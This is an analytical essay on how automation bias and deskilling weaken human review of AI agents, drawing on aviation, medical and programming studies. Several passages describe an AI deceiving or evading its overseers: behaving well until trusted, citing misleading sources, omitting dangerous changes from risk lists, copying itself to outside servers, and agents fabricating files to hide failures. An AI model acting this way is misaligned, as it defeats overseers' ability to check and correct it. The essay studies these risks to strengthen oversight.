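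With automated screening, the user may not find out about the dangerous actions that the classifier misses, because these run without anyone seeing them. People see only the actions that it blocks, which are mostly false alarms, so reviewing them cannot correct the classifier's worst mistakes. Users also can't rely on their own sense of control. Yan found that participants reported a strong sense of control under all three designs, including the one in which they blocked the least.

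Giving the decision back to people who click "approve" without reading would not restore much control. They have the authority to stop a dangerous command but seldom use it. The careful developer in the earlier payment software example let a destructive command run only once in 100,000 requests. At the testers' catch rate of 13.6 percent, one would run about once in every 11,600 requests. A classifier that catches 89 percent does nearly as well as that developer, but only as long as it keeps working as intended. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Such changes are rare and plainly important, so people are more likely to read them.

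*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that AI monitors do most of the reviewing in the internal research of companies building the most advanced AI, and that less than 0.01 percent of what AI agents do there reaches a dedicated human safety reviewer. Sending people so few cases could be a sensible use of reviewers' limited time if the monitors pick the right ones and the reviewers examine them properly. Outside testers have planted failures to see what some of these companies' monitors miss, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers.

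## Automation bias: reviewing the work and deferring to the machine

Because of automation bias, a developer who reads every command may still be a weak check on the coding assistant. Suppose the assistant proposes to delete a folder and explains that no program uses it. The developer reads the command and the explanation, sees that a file in it changed yesterday, and approves the deletion anyway because the assistant has been right all week.

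The term "automation bias" comes from aviation psychology. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied airline pilots in simulated flights. In *Automation Bias*, they used the term for errors people make when automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A pilot making this kind of error reads the machine's message instead of the instruments.

### Errors of commission and omission

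*Automation*, the psychologist Linda Skitka's report to NASA on five experiments, divides these errors into two kinds. In an error of commission, a person follows an automated instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not detect it.

The developer who approves the deletion makes an error of commission. If the assistant instead finishes a large set of changes and lists two as risky, a developer who examines those two and misses a fault in a third makes an error of omission. A prompt before every command mainly raises the risk of errors of commission, because each prompt comes with a proposal. Automated screening raises the risk of errors of omission, because people get used to looking only at what it flags.

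Following wrong advice doesn't prove automation bias. A developer is justified in relying on an assistant that has a good record on this kind of task when nothing on the screen contradicts it. People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject a machine's advice that they had good reason to accept, often because they have seen it fail before. An experimenter who sees only the final answers can't easily tell whether people had good reason to follow or reject the advice. Experimenters usually address this by showing people contrary evidence to see whether they use it, or by comparing them with people who had no advice.

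### A system that is right 99 percent of the time

A reviewer who defers to a very reliable system is usually right to do so. Suppose the assistant proposes 10,000 actions, 100 of which are bad, and a developer working alone would judge 90 percent of the good actions and 90 percent of the bad ones correctly. The developer would want to refuse 90 bad actions and 990 good ones, so the assistant is right in 11 out of 12 disagreements. The developer would make the fewest mistakes by approving everything, which is the right decision 99 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the developer's own judgment.

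That developer also has a catch rate of zero. Approving everything is the best policy only if approving a bad action does less than 11 times as much harm as refusing a good one. That is probably true for a spelling correction, but clearly not for a command that could wipe the company's payment records, when refusing it would delay the work by a few minutes. Whether reliance is justified therefore depends on the stakes as well as the machine's record, and developers who learn to defer on small decisions will be wrong to do the same on the few large ones.

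An assistant's track record is evidence only about situations like those that produced it. An assistant could work faithfully on ordinary repairs, and be right 99 percent of the time, yet still copy itself to an outside server if it ever got the chance. Its reviewers would have learned to trust it from repairs that had no bearing on that danger.

Some experts keep their independence when working with a very accurate system. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without an AI model. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or about 2 percent. In only 12 of those 120 did a pathologist adopt the model's error and do worse as a result, though the other 108 may include cases that the pathologist would have got wrong anyway. The pathologists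 had a basis for disagreeing with the model because they had the tissue images and the training to read them.

### The cockpit experiments

Skitka and her colleagues gave 80 students a simplified flying task on a computer. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

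Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 percent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 percent). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65 percent), although the correct reading was on the same screen, and only one of these students followed none.

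The aid nevertheless raised the average score from 84 correct responses to 89. The averages imply that students gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and lost about six on the 12 where it failed. If a mistake on one of those 12 events does more than 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on one of the other 88, the aid increased the total harm. An organisation that looked only at the average score would still see an improvement.

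These students doubted the aid in general but still followed it in particular cases. They guessed that it announced 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent. Those who felt that the aid took over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

Professional pilots behaved similarly. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to keep the engine running. Asking reviewers how they would handle a doubtful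 recommendation is therefore a poor way to find out what they will do.

Skitka tested whether people had ignored the gauges or had looked at them and discounted what they saw. She gave 70 students a written scenario in which the computer and the gauges conflicted about which engine to shut down, and told them what each source indicated and how reliable it was. On average the students showed no preference for the computer, although some favoured it and others favoured the gauges. She concluded that the errors of commission in the flying task came from a failure to check the gauges. Experiments with doctors suggest that this is only part of the explanation, because doctors have deferred to wrong advice with the evidence in front of them. Making reviewers look at the evidence may therefore not be enough to restore most of their independence.

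### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

Breast X-rays are a good test of automation bias because the image contains the evidence and radiologists are trained to read it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a finding is. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible. The researchers made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

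| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the system's suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate. The least experienced were less than half as accurate as the most experienced when the suggestions were wrong, and even the most experienced got more than half of these mammograms wrong. A hospital that judged its radiologists by their results on an ordinary day would not have known how much the groups differed when the system failed.

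The figures probably overstate the harm that wrong suggestions do. The readers' accuracy with correct suggestions includes any help those suggestions gave, so part of each drop in accuracy is the loss of that help. The AI was also simulated, and its errors were frequent and deliberate, so the results show how radiologists respond to advice presented as an AI's but don't show how often a real product would mislead them. But a safeguard against loss of control has to work in this situation, where a system with a good record gives bad advice.

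### Doctors and language models

Language models explain their advice in fluent prose, which could make errors harder to spot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

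Doctors given the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the faulty set scored 73.3 percent, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second. Since only half of the recommendations in the faulty set contained errors, the loss on those cases could have been about twice as large as the average. Using the advice was optional, and about 70 percent of the doctors in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

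The trial compares bad advice with good advice, so it does not show how the doctors would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that includes this comparison. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without any. Wrong advice can therefore lead reviewers to a wrong answer when they would have reached the right one alone.

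Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, observed this in individual decisions. They asked 46 doctors working in dermatology to answer questions alone, then showed them an AI system's answers with sources. The doctors judged whether the sources supported each answer and could then change their own. Over 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

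To measure deference, Chanda and colleagues used two rates. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a doctor switched to the AI's answer, among those where the doctor was wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which a doctor kept his or her own answer, among those where the doctor was right and the AI was wrong:

relative AI reliance = 110 / 171 = 64 percent

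relative self-reliance = 31 / 48 = 65 percent

An ideal reviewer would score 100 percent on both measures. A reviewer who always deferred would score 100 percent on the first and zero on the second, and one who never listened would score the reverse. The doctors rejected correct advice 61 times and gave up a correct answer for wrong advice 17 times, so undue resistance was the more common mistake. Some of that resistance may have been algorithm aversion. The second measure, relative self-reliance, matters more for control because it shows how often reviewers reject wrong advice when they have already found the right answer.

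Both rates depended strongly on the sources:

| | A source seemed to support the AI's answer | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor switched to right advice | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor kept a right answer against wrong advice | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The doctors were excellent reviewers when no source seemed to support a wrong answer, but when one did, they abandoned a correct answer 15 times out of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the supporting sources at random, so the questions with such sources may also have been harder. Still, the doctors did look at the evidence, as diligent reviewers should, but the AI system had selected it.

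### What happens to average performance

Most research on teams of people and AI addresses a different question, whether the team is more accurate than its members. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, teams did better than people alone but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Compared with the better of the two, teams did worse on tasks that involved making decisions than on tasks that involved creating something. When people alone were more accurate than the AI, combining the two tended to help, which suggests that people could tell when to ignore the AI. When the AI was more accurate, the team tended to do worse than the AI alone.

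These experiments mostly predate current language models, but later medical research has produced similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, cites a synthesis by Wang and colleagues in which doctors with a language model outperformed doctors without one on several diagnostic measures. The size of the gain varied widely, and Wang and colleagues saw a substantial risk of bias in the underlying studies. *AI Consilium* also lists three randomised trials in which doctors using GPT-4 did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone.

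If accuracy were all that mattered, it would often make sense to remove the human from a team that is less accurate than its AI member. But average accuracy gives every case the same weight, and an organisation may reasonably accept many small losses from human interference if the human stops one disaster. That justifies keeping the human only if they do stop it, and we can't tell that from any of these averages. In the cockpit experiment, average performance improved while performance on the aid's failures fell sharply.

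### Expertise, explanations, time and accountability

Expertise gives people some protection. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as inexperienced ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in breast imaging, reports that more highly trained residents had less than a tenth of the odds of automation bias that less trained residents had. The sample of 20 residents is too small for the exact figure to mean much. Experts may also gain less from the advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but made no difference to those of specialists. So the people who benefit most from the advice are often the least able to notice when it is wrong.

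Expertise is also narrow. Mitchell and colleagues point out that experts over-rely on AI when the work is slightly outside their field, such as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. They also describe shortcuts that experienced developers take with coding agents, such as treating an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests, which the agent may also have written.

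Showing reviewers the machine's reasons has often failed to help them find its errors. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and adding a visual explanation of the AI's reasoning did not remove the harm. It also cites an experiment by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though many of the explanations contained errors.

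An explanation helps only if the reviewer can check it more easily than the answer. If the coding assistant says that no program uses a folder, the developer can search for programs that do. If it says that a change is safe because of how the payment system handles simultaneous requests, checking the explanation may be as hard as checking the change. The explanation then mainly reassures the developer. Anthropic avoids a similar problem with its automated classifier by not showing it the assistant's explanations.

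Time pressure should make deference worse, because checking an answer takes longer than agreeing with it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify, and having less time makes any answer harder to verify. But people also defer when they aren't rushed. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case and could have ignored the chatbot.

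The findings on accountability are mixed. When Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance, those pilots did not make significantly fewer errors. However, pilots who said they felt personally accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors than the others. This does not show that accountability prevents bias, because conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more often. The results do suggest that putting a reviewer's name on a form won't be enough to prevent bias, as with the Cigna doctors, who signed every refusal.

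### Judging before seeing the advice

If reviewers lean towards the machine's answer because they see it first, they could record their own answer beforehand. A developer might list the files a repair should touch before seeing the assistant's proposed changes. Any disagreement would then be on record, and the developer would have to go against a written judgement to approve the changes.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American doctors a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration and varied when they saw the AI's analysis. Some doctors saw it before giving their own analysis of a case. The others diagnosed the case first, using ordinary resources, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. Both groups also got a summary of where they and the AI agreed and disagreed.

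Doctors who made their own judgment first scored 75 percent before they saw the AI's analysis and 82 percent afterwards. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent. The difference between 82 and 85 was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to detect a difference of less than about ten points. On the final diagnosis and the next steps for the patient, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, which was statistically significant.

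The trial was not a good test of the main benefit of judging first, which is meant to help when the machine is wrong, even though the result looks like evidence against the practice. The AI scored 87 percent on its own and the researchers did not plant any errors, so deferring to it was usually a good idea. Doctors who judged first improved their decisions about diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. It would take a trial with faulty advice to find out whether seeing the AI's answer first would have led to more harmful changes.

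Answering first also did not protect the dermatologists from wrong advice. They recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's, but still gave up 15 of 23 correct answers when a source seemed to support the wrong one. They might have done worse without that step.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of forcing people to deliberate, in an experiment with 199 participants. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Participants accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than when they were simply shown the advice with an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced this error. A company that chooses its approval screen by customer satisfaction would tend to reject the most effective designs.

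Doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues did not mind judging first. In both groups, at least 95 percent would have used the tool in their daily work. They were diagnosing whole cases, which they would have done anyway. Among doctors who followed the instructions, judging first took about 15 percent longer than seeing the tool's answer first (723 seconds per case against 631). For a developer who uses an assistant to avoid thinking a problem through, forming an independent judgement could take most of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

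### Warnings, second reviewers and ratings

Milder remedies have had uneven results. In a second flying experiment, Skitka assigned 144 students to work alone or in pairs. Some were told that they could check the aid's instructions, others that they had to, and a third group also learned about errors of commission and omission and how to prevent them. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

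Neither the prompt, the order to verify, nor a second crew member reduced errors. Students who had learned about the two kinds of error followed 2.59 out of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with the normal training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. People who know about the bias can become more suspicious of the advice they get, but they still don't know where to look when there is no advice.

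Case-by-case warnings seem more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of 72 doctors with AI training. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and the recommendations for three of them contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical score and coloured traffic light for each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

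The traffic light showed the average rating from three language models made by different developers. Unlike a general warning, it can direct a doctor's attention to the recommendations that need it. But the doctor is now relying on more machines. If all three models miss the same error, the light will be green, which may reassure doctors as a supporting source did in the dermatology study. The trial can't show how often this happens, because its errors were planted rather than made by the models.

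### Two checks that fail together

A plan for controlling AI may count the machine's safeguards and the human reviewer as separate layers. Suppose an automated aid misses 6 percent of problems and a person working alone misses 3 percent. Together they will miss about 0.2 percent (3 percent of 6 percent) only if the person still misses just 3 percent of the problems that the aid missed.

In Skitka's flying task, that assumption was badly wrong. The students missed 3 percent of the critical events when they had no aid, but 41 percent of those that an aid failed to flag. Together, the aid and the student therefore missed about 2.4 percent of events, nearly 14 times as many as we would expect from multiplying their separate miss rates. Anthropic's testers also tended to miss the same commands as its classifier, but they never saw the classifier's decisions, so the overlap must have had a cause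 other than deference, such as commands that looked harmless.

The doctor's answer can also influence the AI's. Everett and colleagues compared the doctors' first three diagnoses with the AI's list. The list contained all three in 3 percent of cases when the AI had not been shown the doctor's answers, and in 48 percent when it had, despite instructions to disregard them. Doctors who asked for a second opinion in this way often got their own opinion back, and might well have taken the agreement as confirmation. To keep the two judgements separate, neither the doctor nor the AI should see the other's answer until both have committed to one.

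Independence requires separate sources of information as well as separate answers. The cockpit gauges were independent of the aid, so students who consulted them could catch its errors. A developer often has no such second source, because the assistant chooses which files to show, writes the summary and reports the test results. Two developers who read the same summary may agree only because they both believed it.

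The experiments so far involve mistakes that researchers planted or that systems made by accident. An AI system working against its overseers could deliberately behave well until reviewers trusted it, attach a real source that appeared to support a false claim, or leave a dangerous change off its list of risks. The experiments with radiologists, dermatologists and students suggest that each of these tactics could mislead attentive people, even without any attempt by the system to persuade them.

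Checks whose errors have different causes would be harder to defeat in this way. For example, before approving the deletion, the developer could use a tool that the assistant does not control to search the company's code for programs that use the folder. This takes longer than reading the explanation, and the developer has to know how to do it without the assistant's help.

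## Deskilling: how reviewers lose the ability to check

A developer searching a company's code for programs that use a folder has to know where to look and how to recognize a reference to it. Developers mostly learn this by tracing faults themselves. If an AI assistant traces the faults for several years, the people who approve its commands may lose the ability to do this search, even if they read each command carefully.

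Deskilling can mean that experienced developers' skills fade or that junior developers never learn them. Practice may restore a faded skill, but someone who never learned it needs a teacher. *Ontological deskilling*, a paper on medical expertise, describes a common account in which a machine takes over a task and people lose the repetition and correction that maintain their skill.

Losing track of what a system is doing, which psychologists call a loss of situation awareness, is a separate problem from losing skill. A developer back from two weeks' holiday is as skilled as before but doesn't know what the assistant has changed. An afternoon of reading may fix this, but an emergency may not leave enough time. The two problems can look alike from outside. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which developers using coding agents became "cognitively distant" from the code they had to review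 and had trouble fixing even simple faults. This could be because they had forgotten how to fix such faults or because they had never known that particular code.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the classic argument about automation and skill in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate most of a job and leave the operator with the tasks they could not automate, along with the duty to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator no longer practises most of the job, so their skills decline, as does their awareness of what the system is doing. But the situations the machine cannot handle tend to be rare and difficult, and they take more skill than the old routine did. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated systems need more training than before, even though automation seems to make their work easier.

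Suppose a developer used to repair 200 faults a year. An assistant that repairs half of them leaves 100 for the developer, who fails on ten. A better assistant repairs 99 percent and leaves only two, probably the hardest, and the developer is now too out of practice to repair either. Unrepaired faults have still fallen from ten a year to two. Bainbridge's argument therefore shows that the human backup contributes less as the machine improves, not that automation makes a system less safe overall. A manager who assumed that the developer still failed on only one fault in ten would expect one unrepaired fault every five years instead of two a year.

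People practise less when a machine does the work, almost by definition. How quickly their skills fade, and whether they fade enough to matter, are empirical questions.

### Endoscopists working without AI

The best-known measurement of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the colon that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

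*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the examination date determined whether the system was on, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with examinations done without AI in the three months after it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience.

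Their unassisted adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study was observational, and the two groups of patients differed. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected detection rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. The drop remained after adjustment for age and sex. However, the clinics had no recorded reason for more than a third of the examinations, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

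Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), offered other explanations. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. (The later count leaves out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the introduction, so the real increase was probably larger.) New technology also tends to bring other changes in how a clinic works. Osmani doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might have changed their habits instead.

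In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) called such a change of habit "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and focus on something else, such as exposing the whole lining of the colon or judging which growths matter. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

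Budzyń and his co-authors replied that they had meant only to generate hypotheses, and called for carefully designed trials. They also compared their result with aviation, citing *Flying the Needles* by Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) as evidence that excessive automation had diminished pilots' manual skills. Pilots are a natural comparison because they have to take over when the automation fails. But flying by hand depends partly on physical coordination, which may fade at a different rate from the judgement a reviewer needs. Pilots also usually know when the autopilot is off, whereas a developer may get no sign that an assistant's advice has become unreliable.

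### Unassisted performance after the AI is removed

A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Yuichi Mori co-authored both this trial and the Polish study.

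| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. Six doctors did worse at the end than at the start, five did better and two were unchanged, which is about what chance would produce.

These results are weaker evidence against deskilling than they appear. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish drop. The AI also did not significantly change their performance while it was on, so they may have relied on it too little for their own skills to suffer. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial also had no comparison group that worked without AI throughout,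 and the inexperienced doctors had well over a year between the first and last phases to gain experience, which could have hidden some deskilling. Pedersen and colleagues note the same difficulty in a study by Okumura and colleagues, who followed endoscopists for three years after a clinic introduced AI and found no decline in unassisted detection.

The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. The Polish doctors used AI on some days but not others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. They also point to an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues, in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when a detection system was on. If doctors get used to waiting for the system to mark a spot, they may search less even on days when it is off, but regain the habit of searching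 once it is off for good.

That would be good news for medicine, but less so for human approval as a safeguard. Reviewers use the AI every day, as the Polish doctors did, but they have to catch its mistakes without first having months of unassisted work to recover their skills. They also may not know when they need to rely on their own judgment, whereas the Polish doctors knew when they were working without AI.

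*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one. Doctors can clearly perform worse without AI after they start using it, but nobody has yet shown that AI caused the decline or that the decline lasts.

### Programmers learning a new library

Randomised experiments give firmer evidence that AI can prevent people from learning a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before. Half could ask an AI assistant, which could produce complete solutions, while the others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

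The programmers with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for the others, according to a summary by Anthropic, where the researchers worked. (The paper also reports a 17 percent difference, but its figure of 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15 percent.) The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The largest gap was in questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails, which is the skill a reviewer of AI-written code most needs. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned it by getting stuck. The median programmer in that group ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and programmers had to understand how Trio works to fix many of these errors. Some in the AI group said afterwards that they had felt "lazy" and wished they had paid more attention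 to the details.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and identified six ways of using the assistant:

| How people used the AI | Number of people | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
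| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69 percent, as high as the average for programmers without AI. Asking only about concepts was also nearly as fast as having the assistant write everything. It seems possible to use AI without learning less. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may already have been better or more curious programmers. The groups are also very small. The table suggests which habits are worth testing, but it does not show that a company could raise its developers' scores by requiring them.

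The experiment lasted about an hour and covered one library, so it can't show what happens over a career. Tom Smykowski, a writer quoted by InfoQ (2026), objected that it shows how AI affects learning something new, not how it affects programmers in general. The objection is fair, although developers have to learn new things throughout their careers. Shen and Tamkin expect the effect to be larger with agents, which require even less work from the user than a chat assistant does, but they did not test this.

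### Other experiments on learning with AI

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a similar result from a larger trial in education, which Bastani and colleagues ran with about 1,000 high-school students. Students who could use GPT-4 freely did 48 percent better than the control group on math practice problems, but 17 percent worse on a later exam without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that a tutor version of the AI, designed to support students' own reasoning, largely removed this harm.

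The effect can appear within a single session. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 354 people worked on fraction problems. Some had an assistant that had been given the answers, and they could get one by typing "answer?". After 12 problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and set three more. People who had used it solved fewer of these and gave up more readily. Adults are unlikely to forget fractions over 12 problems, so the result probably reflects lower effort more than lost knowledge. A reviewer who has stopped trying is no better a check than one who has lost the skill, but should recover more easily.

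Other results are more favourable. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people analysed a problem, some with AI, and then answered questions about it without AI. Those who had used AI did no worse, and less educated participants did slightly better. But the questions came immediately afterwards and concerned the same problem, so they tested what people had taken in more than what they had learned to do. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also cites a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues, which found that AI helped people while they had it and detected no change in their skill afterwards. The paper concludes that the experiments so far do not establish a durable loss of skill.

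These experiments do show that people's work with AI is a poor guide to what they can do alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants who used AI on logic puzzles did noticeably worse when they later worked alone, while those who never asked for help improved substantially with practice. An organisation that judges its reviewers by their assisted work will therefore tend to overestimate how well they would cope if the AI went wrong.

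### Training AI on the approvals of weak reviewers

Weak review could also change the AI system. Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that starts when a reviewer who is tired or has lost track of the work approves plans quickly because they read well. If developers count approvals as successes, training will favour whatever gets approved. The system may then produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. Such output makes careful review less likely, which leads to more easy approvals.

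Nobody has to intend this. Developers want approval to indicate that a person has checked the work and found it sound, but they can record only the approval. The better a system becomes at obtaining approvals, the less those approvals may show about the quality of its work. Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", and the evidence for its steps is uneven:

| Step in the loop | Evidence for it | Evidence still missing |
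|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve more bad actions as they tire | Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session | The same test with developers at their own work |
| Approval counts as success | Companies commonly train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how often users disapprove | Proof that approvals at permission prompts enter training |
| Training makes output easier to approve | Users prefer models that flatter them | A measured change in an agent's plans caused by careless approvals |
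| Easier output weakens review | Explanations and sources have led people to accept wrong answers | A study that follows the same reviewers and system over time |

The complete loop is therefore a conjecture, though a plausible one. Mitchell and colleagues propose looking for part of it by checking whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue. They also note that companies are moving towards training models on feedback from other AI systems. This would weaken the loop, because training would include fewer approvals from tired people, but it would also remove some of the correction that attentive people provide.

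Deskilling could weaken human review more than fatigue alone would. A tired reviewer gives useful feedback again after a night's sleep, but rest doesn't help a reviewer who can no longer tell a sound change from a flawed one. That reviewer's approvals are uninformative, and developers can't easily tell them from informed ones.

A system could also learn from human review which faults people overlook. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed their failures, for example by fabricating files. If reviewers reliably catch one kind of failure and miss another, training on their approvals will discourage the kind they catch. This could produce a system that evades its reviewers without any goal of escaping human control, and the same behaviour would be useful to a system that did have that goal.

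### Will people adapt?

Some people think these effects are modest and temporary, because users will learn when to trust AI agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions, which requires following a long plan as it unfolds. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust to them.

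People also adapt to feedback, which comes immediately after a useless search result but late or never after a bad approval. The Polish endoscopists may have adapted too. If the system marks most polyps, searching less hard is efficient when it is on. Such adaptation improves ordinary work but makes the reviewer less useful when the AI fails.

### Skills that no longer matter

People have handed many skills over to machines without much harm. Van de Sande and colleagues give calculators and autopilots as examples of tools that people came to trust as they shifted their skills elsewhere. Shen and Tamkin think some programming skills, such as remembering exact syntax, will matter less, which is partly why they left code writing out of their quiz.

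A reviewer can safely lose a skill if something else would catch the machine's errors. Developers can forget command syntax, for example, because the computer will usually reject an incorrect command immediately. But a change to payment software might run smoothly and occasionally charge a customer twice. Developers still need debugging skills to notice such an error and work out its cause, unless another check that doesn't depend on the assistant can take their place.

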